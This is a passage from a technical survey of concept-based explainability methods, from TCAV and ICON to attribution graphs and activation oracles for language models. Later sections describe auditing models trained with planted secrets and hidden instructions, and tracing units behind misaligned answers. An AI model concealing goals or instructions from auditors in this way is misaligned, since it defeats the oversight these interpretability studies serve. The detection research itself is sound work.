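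A classifier can be accurate without having learned the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers to detect 148 kinds of object from a network's activity. For each object, they then trained a second classifier to detect images that the first had wrongly classified as containing it. The second "horse" classifier's examples of horses were all images without a horse that had been mistaken for one. Averaged over all the objects, the second classifiers were still 74% accurate at detecting the real object, compared with 81% for the originals. The two CAVs had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. Some similarity is inevitable because the first classifier selected the second one's examples, but the second classifiers' accuracy shows how accurately a classifier can detect an object from context alone. Classifiers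 that ignored position, or that had to match the concept's location in the image, generally gave CAVs closer to the intended concept.

Even a perfect CAV can have a high score just because the concept is common in the class. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under strict conditions, the average derivative in the last layer approximates how strongly the concept is present in inputs that the model assigns to the class. The paper calls this the concept's necessity. Sufficiency is how often the model assigns the class when the concept is present. If 98 of the 100 images that the model labels "zebra" have stripes, but 400 images in the whole set have stripes, then stripes are highly necessary in this sense but lead to the label only about a quarter of the time. Grass could be just as necessary if most of the zebras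 stand on it.

One remedy is to analyse all the available concepts together. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) does this by dividing up the variance of a layer's activity. It first finds combinations of concepts and combinations of neurons that vary together. Within each combination, it adds the concepts one at a time, starting with the strongest, and credits each only with the variance that the earlier ones did not explain. If sex explains 40% of the variance and income explains 10%, all of which sex also explains, the method credits the full 40% to sex and none to income. This reduces false alarms but could hide a weaker concept that the model uses.

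The researchers tested ICON on a skin cancer classifier trained on images without a circular microscope border. They added the border to the test images and made it increasingly common in melanomas. A linear classifier that tested each concept separately gave the border up to 12% of the total importance, while ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. In networks trained to rely on the border, its share rose to as much as 43%.

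Unlike TCAV scores, ICON's results can also be compared across layers, because the shares add up to 1 in every layer. Kim and colleagues had found that simple concepts such as colours were detectable throughout a network, while objects became easier to detect in later layers, so a TCAV score depends on which layer the user tests. With ICON, the microscope border was present in the early layers of both the normal and the spurious network, as one would expect of something visible in the image, but it persisted into the last layers only in the spurious one.

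In a model that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, ICON pointed to sex as the main concept in the output. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. The retraining is much stronger evidence that the model relied on sex than ICON's decomposition alone, which is based on associations.

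*ConceptBasis* (2026) applies a similar principle to the directions themselves. It estimates them all in one regression, so each reflects the effect of its concept with the other concepts held fixed. It also merges synonyms so that two directions don't represent the same concept.

### Where the concepts to test come from

All these methods can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV missed the hospital tag because the user tried only medical concepts. Participants in the zebra study asked whether low scores meant that the image was not a zebra to the network or just that the list of concepts was incomplete. ICON at least measures how much of the output the tested concepts leave unexplained. In a model that predicted age from brain scans, age and 30 other concepts left about 22% of the variance in the output unexplained. This could mean that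 a concept was missing or that the network represented one in a nonlinear way, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

Grouping explanations can suggest concepts to test. In ImageNet, SpRAy found a group of "carton" images with a Chinese watermark. A user could train a CAV for "watermark" with those images as the concept examples, then calculate its TCAV score for every other class. The comparison images should be cartons without the watermark, because with random photographs the CAV's classifier could separate the two sets by detecting cartons instead of the watermark.

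If the watermarked cartons also differ from the rest in other ways, the user can paste the watermark onto a variety of photographs and average the change in the network's activity. Pahde and colleagues used similar pairs of images, with and without a timestamp, to establish the true direction of their timestamps. Nothing else differs within a pair, so the resulting direction is not confused with other concepts, though it may include the network's response to the edges of the pasted patch.

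The user should inspect the group before training on it. In Delzer and Bender's test on faces, only six of the 30 images in one group had the intended cue. If the other 24 are like the comparison images, the difference between the averages is only a fifth of what it would be if all 30 had the cue, and any background the 24 happen to share could easily outweigh it.

*ConEx* (2026) automates both discovery and the move to testing. It finds concepts for each class, then builds a CAV for each concept from the difference between the average activity for image regions that show it and the average for regions that show other concepts. Whichever method the user chooses, the TCAV score should be computed on images that weren't used to form the groups. When a search covers many groups, some tend to look striking by chance, and they will look just as striking when tested on the same images.

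## Asking questions of a store of explanations

TCAV requires example pictures and a new calculation for each concept a user wants to test. Another approach is to compute an explanation in terms of named concepts once for every image in a collection and save the explanations in a database. The analyst can then answer questions, such as how often a classifier relies on a bed to recognise a bedroom, by searching the database without running the classifier again.

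### What each record contains

Explanations are easiest to count when each is a short list of concepts instead of a set of scores. One such list is a minimal sufficient explanation, a set of image parts that is enough on its own to keep the class score high, but would not be if any part were removed. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each ImageNet validation image into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence with the rest blurred or blacked out. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the picture.

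Patches have no names, so an analyst can't count them across images. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, instead used objects that people had outlined and labelled, such as "bed" and "wall". Let $f_y(x)$ be the score for class $y$ on image $x$, and let $x_S$ be the image with everything blurred except the objects in the set $S$. The set is sufficient if

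$$f_y(x_S) \ge 0.95\, f_y(x)$$

and minimal if no smaller set inside it also passes this test. Trying every combination would take too long, so the search starts from a fully blurred image, reveals one object at a time and keeps the three most promising combinations at each step. The sets it found most often had about three objects.

Suppose a photograph scores 10 for "bedroom". It scores 7 with only the bed visible, 2 with only the wall and 9.6 with both, so {bed, wall} is a minimal sufficient explanation. Also revealing a lamp might raise the score to 9.9, but the record would not include the lamp. The record also leaves out evidence against the label, because the search assumes that revealing more of the image generally raises the score.

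An image can have several such explanations. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two per image when the explanations share no patches, and nearly five when they may share one. The first average is hard to reconcile with another of their tables, in which 79% of images have only one explanation without overlap. A store with one explanation per image may therefore leave out others that are equally good.

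### Six images and five kinds of question

Here is a small invented store:

| Image | Predicted class | Concepts sufficient for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bedroom | Bed |
| 2 | Bedroom | Bed, wall |
| 3 | Bedroom | Bed, wall |
| 4 | Bedroom | Wall, curtain |
| 5 | Living room | Sofa, wall |
| 6 | Living room | Sofa, lamp |

A user might ask, "What percentage of bedroom explanations include both a bed and a wall?" The database has one row for each concept in each explanation, so image 2 takes up two rows. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the question becomes:

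```sql
SELECT 100.0 * COUNT(*) /
       (SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT image)
        FROM explanations
        WHERE class = 'bedroom')
FROM (SELECT image
      FROM explanations
      WHERE class = 'bedroom'
        AND concept IN ('bed', 'wall')
      GROUP BY image
      HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT concept) = 2) AS found;
```

The inner query at the bottom finds the bedroom images whose explanations include both concepts, which are images 2 and 3. The rest of the query divides that count, 2, by the total number of bedroom images, 4, to get 50%.

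This is not the percentage of bedrooms that contain both a bed and a wall. Image 1 surely has a wall too, but the bed alone was enough.

The same store can answer other kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often? | How often do explanations for "bedroom" include a bed? | In 3 of 4 images |
| Which concepts together? | What else is in the "bedroom" explanations that include a wall? | A bed in two, a curtain in one |
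| Which class relies on it most? | Which class has a wall in the largest share of its explanations? | Bedroom, with 3 of 4 against 1 of 2 |
| What separates two classes? | Which concepts occur in explanations for "bedroom" but not "living room"? | Bed and curtain |
| What happens when it is absent? | What is in the "bedroom" explanations that do not include a bed? | Wall and curtain |

These answers depend on which explanations the analyst saved. Suppose a bed and a lamp would also have been sufficient in image 4. If the store held that set instead, all four bedroom explanations would include a bed.

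### Removing a concept

The last answer in the table describes images whose explanation doesn't include a bed. A user who asks what happens without a bed probably wants to know whether removing the bed would change the prediction, and a single sufficient set doesn't show that. If {wall, curtain} and {bed, lamp} are the only minimal sufficient sets for image 4, removing the bed leaves the wall and curtain, which are still enough for the same prediction. Changing the prediction requires removing something from each set, such as the bed and the curtain.

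In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a prediction when they erase all the others from the network's internal activity, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the prediction. They then count how often each set occurs across images with the same outcome, such as trucks that the network misclassifies. An image can have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but in most of the cases they studied, ten or fewer were enough to cover every image. To keep the search manageable, they assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one.

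### From a question in words to a query

Few users can write SQL, so some systems use a language model to translate their questions into queries. The forerunner of these systems, TalkToModel, works with tables of data. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to turn questions into commands in a small SQL-like language. The system runs the commands and inserts the results into prewritten sentences. It computes several attributions, using LIME and a version of SHAP, and picks the one whose top features, when slightly altered, change the prediction most.

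The best language model produced exactly the right command for 63.5% to 76.8% of test questions, depending on the dataset. In a user study, 45 healthcare workers correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed with TalkToModel, compared with 66.1% with a conventional dashboard. The questions had definite answers that both tools could compute, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. The study therefore tested how easily people could retrieve an answer, not whether they could notice an unexpected flaw.

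Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) extended this approach to a store of image explanations in *GLARE*, because a complete global explanation of an image classifier can contain thousands of rules, while users usually have a specific question. The store contains minimal sufficient explanations of how VGG19, a model similar to VGG-16, classifies images from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with labelled objects.

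They wrote 24 query templates, ranging from simple percentages to comparisons between classes, and filled them with object and scene names to generate 50,000 pairs of questions and queries. They used these pairs to tune Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google. When a user asks a question, the tuned model writes the query, the system checks and runs it, and another small language model puts the result into words. The system also displays supporting images.

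The researchers scored each query by running it and comparing the result with that of a correct query on the same database. The baseline used fixed text patterns to recognise each type of question.

| Test questions | Tuned model | Fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| New questions about ADE20K | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| Questions about another dataset, Pascal VOC | 89.6% | Not reported |
| Misspelled questions about ADE20K | 79.6% | 48.7% |
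| Known types of question in unfamiliar wording | 45.1% | Not reported |
| Questions needing new kinds of SQL | 19.5% | Not reported |

Without tuning, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.2%. Model size mattered little, since the tuned 2-billion-parameter version did as well as the 27-billion one on ADE20K. Vasu and Mangannavar report that accuracy on misspelled questions was 89% of the accuracy on correctly spelled ones. This implies that accuracy with correct spelling was about 89% instead of 95.2%, so subtracting one row of the table from another would overstate how much misspelling lowered accuracy. The fixed patterns did better on questions with bad grammar, 84.3% to 67.9%, because they match particular words and ignore most of the sentence.

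The tuned model got only 49% of questions about combinations of several objects right, even among the known templates. With unfamiliar questions, it usually wrote a query that ran but answered a different question. In the last two tests, about 99% of its queries ran without an error, but only 35% gave the right result. It got none of the seven questions with double negatives right, though all seven queries ran. Vasu and Mangannavar call it "graceful degradation" when the model falls back on the nearest template it knows, but a user would see a plausible answer and no warning.

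All these percentages measure how well questions are translated into queries. If every explanation in the database were wrong, the scores could be just as high, since the correct query would return the same wrong answer. This is clearest in the Pascal VOC test, because Vasu and Mangannavar describe its database as built from the dataset's annotations.

### How faithful the stored explanations are

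For the quality of the explanations themselves, Vasu and Mangannavar cite two scores from the earlier work by Vasu and colleagues. Both compare the class score for an altered image with the score for the original:

- **Fidelity−** is the fraction of the score that remains when only one sufficient set is visible. Higher is better, and the average was 0.992, with a standard deviation of 0.090.
- **Fidelity+** is the fraction that remains after removing every concept in any of the sufficient sets. Lower is better, and the average was 0.113, with a standard deviation of 0.297.

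Fidelity− is expected to be high, because the search accepts a set only if it keeps at least 95% of the score. Fidelity+ is more informative. On average, the score nearly disappears without the listed concepts, so the explanations usually include most of the evidence. But the standard deviation is more than twice the average, so the result varies greatly between images. For example, the average and standard deviation would be almost the same as those reported if seven images in eight lost their whole score and the eighth kept 90% of it. For an image like the eighth, the network must be using something that the record leaves out. Fidelity+ was also worse for a vision transformer, at 0.314.

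As with VisionLogic, the blurring itself can affect the score. The outline of a blurred region can also reveal what was there, so Vasu and colleagues softened the edges. They plan to paint objects out realistically instead of blurring them.

A sufficient set also need not distinguish one class from another, because the same explanation may hold for several classes. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) point this out in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, which pools similar explanations based on the parts of objects. To test how well their sets predict the network's choices, Vasu and colleagues arranged them in an ordered list of rules, such as "if there is a bed and a wall, answer 'bedroom'". The list agreed with VGG19 on 73.5% of new ADE20K images, but on only 50.3% of images in a dataset of object parts. They suggest that the 75.7% agreement for the vision transformer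 amounts to about 85% of its behaviour, given that the transformer is only about 90% accurate. This adjustment isn't justified, because they compared the list with the network's predictions, whether or not those were correct.

### Searching a network's units by text or image

A store can also have one record for each internal unit instead of each image. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) built such a store in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025). They used CLIP, a type of model that turns both images and text into vectors and places a picture's vector near that of its description.

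For each unit, SemanticLens finds about 30 images that activate it strongly, crops them with concept relevance propagation and averages the CLIP vectors of the crops. This average, $\vartheta_k$, represents unit $k$. A search for "watermark" turns the word into a vector $q$ and ranks the units by

$$s(q, \vartheta_k) - s(q_0, \vartheta_k)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $q_0$ is the vector for an empty text. Subtracting the second term removes similarity that has nothing to do with the word. A user can search with a picture in the same way. These searches find units that respond to a concept. To find out whether the network uses them for a class, SemanticLens calculates their relevance separately.

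In ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier, a search for "person" found one unit for hijabs and another for dark skin. The network also used the dark-skin unit to recognise steel drums. Some units relevant to the class "ox" matched none of the labels the researchers had tried. The researchers inspected these units by hand and found that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. Being able to find such unexpected concepts is an advantage over TCAV, which can only detect concepts the user thinks to test.

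The researchers then listed valid concepts for "ox", such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as carts, palm trees and Indian people, and checked which ones the relevant units matched. To test how much the spurious cues mattered, they generated pictures that contained the cues but no ox, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real photographs of oxen. They used AUC, the probability that a random photograph of an ox scores higher than a random generated picture. It was above 0.98 for each cue alone, so a palm tree by itself was far from enough to make the network classify a picture as an ox. All three cues together raised the scores enough to lower the AUC to 0.91 and put "ox" among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

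In an audit of 26 more ImageNet classes, every class had relevant units that matched spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". The researchers ranked units by their highest relevance on any test image, so the audit doesn't show how often the network used these concepts.

They also audited a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. Units for red skin and plasters were highly relevant to the "other" class, and units for rulers were slightly more relevant to "melanoma". Removing 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output made the network only slightly less sensitive to these cues. Adding a red tint still reduced its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Evidently, the units that the search found did not carry all the information about the cues. Retraining on images with artificial rulers, plasters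 and red tints worked much better.

### Four errors that lead to the same answer

The correct answer to "What percentage of bedroom explanations include a bed?" in the invented store is 75%. Any of the following errors would change it to 50%:

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanation | The outline of the blurred bed in image 2 gives it away, so the wall alone seems sufficient | Paint the bed out and run the network again |
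| Wrong concept label | The record for image 1 calls the bed a sofa | Compare a sample of labels with the images |
| Wrong query | The query divides by all six images instead of the four bedrooms | Read the query |
| Unrepresentative inputs | The analyst saved only images 1 and 4 | Compare the collection with the images the network will be used on |

Programs often assign wrong labels. Rathore and Tadepalli label the parts of new images by matching them to a few annotated ones, and the labels were right 84.3% of the time on average across 158 classes. If errors were independent, all the labels in a three-part explanation would be right about 60% of the time.

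Canizales and colleagues take their concepts from CLIP's text vectors, and some of the results are strange. One of the most common explanations for satellite images of annual crops was "fairy", and one for ships included "sausage". CLIP itself was the classifier in these cases, so it may really associate the images with these words, or the text vectors may not represent what the words mean. For other networks, the researchers had to translate between the network's activity and CLIP's, which can introduce further errors. They suggest this may be why VGG19 appeared to rely on irrelevant concepts more than the other networks did.

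Labels can also be too vague. In Vasu and colleagues' summary for "bedroom", the explanation for 7% of the images was "wall and background". If that background included a watermark that no annotator had outlined, a search for "watermark" would not find it.

A well-written answer gives no sign of any of this. When asked which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, GLARE answered that sculptures "most often appear with walls (80% of the time)". This describes which objects occur together in explanations, though it sounds like a fact about living rooms. It is also based on only 15 images, so even if these were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%.

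Some evidence suggests that conversation makes people less critical. He and Aishwarya (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, found that people understood an AI system better and trusted it more with a conversational interface than with a dashboard. But both groups relied on the system too much, and using a large language model for the conversation made this worse. He and Aishwarya suggest that explanations make people overestimate how well they understand the system. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) raises the same concern about the fluency of language models, and recommends designs that communicate a model's limitations clearly.

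GLARE displays the counts and three example images next to its answer. A user could see from the images that a bed had been labelled as a sofa, but would have to read the SQL to notice that the query had divided by the wrong number.

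## Pooling explanations in language models

An image classifier gives one label per picture, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and picks the next token from those with high scores. A 50-token answer therefore has 50 outputs to explain, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers can simplify this by asking questions with very short answers and explaining only the first token.

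Prompts are also hard to line up. Like photographs, they have no shared columns, and the third word of one doesn't correspond to the third word of another. Adding up each word's scores across prompts doesn't solve this, because a word like "capital" can mean a city in one prompt and money in another. Internal units are easier to compare, since the model has the same neurons whatever the prompt. An analyst can record what a neuron does on each prompt and pool the records.

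### A graph that holds for one prompt

The records come from attribution graphs, like the one with the intermediate step for Texas. Their nodes are the input tokens, the internal units, and the most likely next tokens.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, build such graphs from the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They add up the five highest logits to get a target $T$, then score each neuron by its activity $m$ times the gradient of the target:

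$$\alpha = m \cdot \frac{\partial T}{\partial m}$$

The graph includes only neurons whose score is above 0.5% of $T$. If $T$ is 80, the threshold is 0.4, so a neuron with an activity of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 is included because its score is $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The weight of a link between two neurons is the earlier neuron's activity times the gradient of the later neuron with respect to the earlier one.

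The gradients come from a relative of LRP that replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a constant. For example, a common nonlinear function turns 4 into about 3.93, so the method treats it as multiplication by 0.98. On another prompt, the same step might turn −4 into −0.07, which makes the constant 0.02, and every path through that neuron would contribute almost nothing. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws information from at each position, although this too changes with the prompt. The graph therefore describes how the model processes one prompt, and it does not explain why the model attended to some tokens rather than others.

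Graphs are also slow to read. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a short factual prompt can produce a graph of 600 to 5,000 units even in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to interpret one graph.

### Grouping units by what drives them and what they promote

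ADAG automates the reading of graphs and pools the results over many prompts. For each prompt, it traces a graph and gives every neuron two profiles. The input profile lists how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity. The output profile lists how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each likely next token.

A common shortcut is to look only at the words on which a neuron is most active. Arora and colleagues tested this on 128 random neurons from each layer. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions at later positions. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to predicting the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

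The next step measures how similar two neurons are. For each prompt $c$, let $a_c$ be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and $b_c$ that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. If $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose graphs contain both neurons, their overall similarity is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c + b_c}$$

The fraction is the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is high only when both are high. The table compares it with an ordinary average for three invented pairs of neurons.

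| Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the last pair, both neurons respond to the same words, but one tends to promote the tokens that the other suppresses. Arora and colleagues often saw such pairs, which an ordinary average still counts as somewhat similar. If both neurons were in the same group, their effects would partly cancel when a researcher switched the group off, and the group would look unimportant.

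The formula treats two neurons that appear together in one prompt the same as two that appear together in fifty, so some similarities are based on very little evidence. Neurons that never appear in the same graph get a similarity of zero. For example, the formula will not directly link a neuron for Texas and one for California that appear only in different prompts, even though they may play the same role.

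Spectral clustering then sorts the neurons into groups, as it does with heatmaps in SpRAy, except that the user chooses the number of groups. A language model generates candidate descriptions of each group from the group's average profile. A second model predicts the profile from only a description and the prompts. ADAG scores each description by the correlation between the predicted and true profiles, and keeps the one with the highest score. It does this separately for inputs and outputs, and another language model condenses the two descriptions into a short label.

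### What ADAG found in questions about state capitals

Arora and colleagues tested the method on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers had already worked out by hand that the model answers these by retrieving the state and then its capital.

They first compared ways of forming 64 groups. Size variation is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. Cohesion is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when units are closer to their own group than to others. The last column is the share of pairs within a group whose effects on the output all have opposite signs.

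| Method | Size variation | Cohesion | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary average, negatives set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Ordinary average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1.5% |
| k-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on the joined profiles | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on the joined profiles | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

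The largest improvement came from comparing neurons prompt by prompt instead of joining all their profiles into one long list. Using the harmonic mean added a smaller improvement. A cohesion of 0.19 is still low, so many neurons lie near the border between groups. A variant the researchers rejected reached 0.27, but its groups were very uneven in size.

Next, they compared a machine's descriptions of eight hand-assembled groups with a human expert's. For inputs, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.774 for the machine and 0.779 for the expert. For outputs, the machine scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The machine had an advantage, because its description was the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score used in the comparison. The scorer was also a language model, which may work better with another model's wording.

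The most important test was to switch groups off. With nothing changed, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect on their own. The researchers report detailed results for three questions, and twelve groups appear in all three sets of results. The table shows three of the twelve:

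| Group switched off | Answer should be Austin | Answer should be Sacramento | Answer should be Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not[Warwick geography]" | Austin 96.9% | Sacramento 94.5% | Georgia 62.9%, Atlanta 33.6% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% | California 87.1% | Georgia 96.5% |
| "state name bias" | Austin 94.1% | Sacramento 74.2%, Los 14.6% | Atlanta 43.6%, Georgia 34.0% |

The Warwick group is unrelated to these questions, so it serves as a rough baseline. Without the "capital city first token" group, the model named the state instead of the capital every time, as expected from the group's label. This is much better evidence that the group has a general role than a single graph could give.

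The "state name bias" label was less successful. On the Atlanta question, the model tended to answer "Georgia", and switching the group off made the correct answer the most likely one. But on the Sacramento question, switching it off mainly raised the probability of "Los", the start of "Los Angeles", and made "California" slightly more likely instead of less, so the group evidently does something besides promoting state names.

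The labels are also unstable. Arora and colleagues publish two lists of labels for the same 64 groups. One group is labeled "western state capitals" in the first list and "Montana capitals" in the second. Another is labeled "Huntington state names" in one list and "West North" in the other. A user who searched for groups by label would get different results from the two lists.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a case of harmful medical advice and found groups of neurons that made such advice more or less frequent.

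### Grouping units with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo group units with fixed rules instead of clustering them. Starting from the graph for one prompt, they have a language model write four or five short probe prompts about the concepts in it, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". They then measure how each unit in the graph responds to every probe.

Pooling explanations can correct a mistaken first impression. One unit was most active on "is" in the original prompt, so it seemed to detect that word. Across the probes, it was most active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital". Its role was therefore to promote "capital" as the next word.

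The rules assign each unit to one of four roles. A unit that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word. Units in the other three roles respond to a family of related words, respond diffusely to a relationship, or promote a particular next word. Units with the same role and name form a group. A researcher can trace any assignment to the threshold that produced it, which is harder with spectral clustering. But Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds on pilot cases and did not measure how much the groups depend on the thresholds.

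For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 units into eight groups, while a hand-labelled graph had 21 units in five groups. To test the groups, the researchers suppressed those for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the answer changed to the second state's capital. When they tried to switch each of the other 49 states to Texas, the automatic groups worked 40 times and the hand-labelled groups 38 times. Random units from the same layers never worked, and the most influential units in the graph worked at most six times.

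The method worked less consistently on other subjects:

| Question | Swaps tested | Success with groups | Success with random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

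A swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked at any of the strengths tried. The random units had the same number of chances, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates are higher than a user would get from a single attempt. Some combinations also amplified units that directly promote the target answer. If a swap produces "Austin" by amplifying units that promote "Austin", we learn little about how the model normally reaches that answer. Birardi and Paulo did not compare their rules with a clustering method such as ADAG's. All four of their tasks involve recalling two linked facts.

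### Comparing units between sets of outputs

ADAG and probe prompting both begin with a task that the researcher has chosen. To look for the causes of unexpected behaviour, an analyst can instead compare two sets of outputs and rank the units by how differently they contributed. If $\bar A_k$ is the average attribution of unit $k$ over a set, the difference is

$$\Delta_k = \bar A_k^{\text{unwanted}} - \bar A_k^{\text{normal}}$$

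OpenAI did this with a model that sometimes gave misaligned answers, meaning ones that conflicted with its intended behaviour. The researchers sampled the model until they had 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They then selected the 100 units whose attribution differed most between the aligned and misaligned answers. If the prompts within a pair had differed, these units might have reflected only a difference in subject.

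To see what these units represented, the researchers looked for the vocabulary tokens whose vectors were most similar to each unit's. Many of these tokens were related to misalignment. The first unit matched "outrage", the second "murdering" and the fourth "fraudulent", and the researchers give similar examples for nine of the first fifteen units. Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't require anyone to supply a list of concepts in advance.

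However, picking the top 100 always produces 100 units, even if none of them matters. If none of 100,000 units really differed between the two kinds of answer, and the errors were normally distributed, the top 100 would still be more than three standard errors above zero. The related words make it unlikely that the whole list arose by chance, but they do not show that any particular unit caused the behaviour. OpenAI measured the causal effect of each unit separately.

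Researchers can also compare two models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron in a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The method needs no trained dictionary of units, such as a sparse autoencoder. In a separate test, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

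Attribution matters in these comparisons because, as in images, a unit can be active without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include preliminary evidence that a unit's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the unit will change the model's behaviour.

### Asking about internal activity in words

Some researchers skip the units and train a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They put placeholder tokens in the copy's prompt, add the recorded activity at those positions, and follow it with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" If $h$ is the copy's own activity at a placeholder and $v$ is the recorded activity, the new activity is

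$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This scales all recorded activity to a size that the copy can handle. The copy then learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model was given, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the copy to give the words just before or after the recorded activity.

An oracle's answer is hard to check because the activity has no label to compare it with. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One test used 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal activity. In another test, models followed hidden instructions, and the corresponding figures were 59% and 52%. A simpler method that only prompted the model did better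 than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret tested.

An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the prompt from the activity without learning anything about the model. To rule this out, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles for three open-weight models recovered some information that was not in the prompt. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, they were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies.

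Oracles can also compare models. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted the original model's activity from that of a fine-tuned version on the same prompt and asked the oracle to describe the result. The oracle generally identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, and did about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. But the formula above discards the length of $v$, so a tiny difference between two models reaches the oracle at the same strength as a large one. An auditor should therefore check the size of the difference before asking the oracle to describe it.

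The success rates imply many wrong answers, which users cannot easily recognise. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. The planted secrets are also simpler than the changes that ordinary training makes to a model.

### Answers that a user can trace

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes the answers easier to audit by limiting what the second model receives. An encoder turns the activity at each token into a list of 16 concepts from a vocabulary of 32,768. A decoder, another copy of the language model, receives only these concepts and the question. The encoder has no access to the question, so it can't tailor the list to it.

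The encoder and decoder learn together from ordinary web text. The encoder receives the model's activity for 16 tokens, and the decoder learns to predict the next 16. The researchers then train the decoder further on questions about what the model assumes about its users. A separate program describes each concept using the texts that activate it most, so people can compare the decoder's answers with the descriptions of the concepts it used.

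Huang and colleagues tried this on 50 harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuses, typically citing the user's safety. They asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. The same description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for reasons unrelated to the law. The agreement would also mean little if the concept was just as active for harmless requests. Even if the concept does represent the law, it could be active without causing the refusal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design an experiment that directly tests why the model refused.

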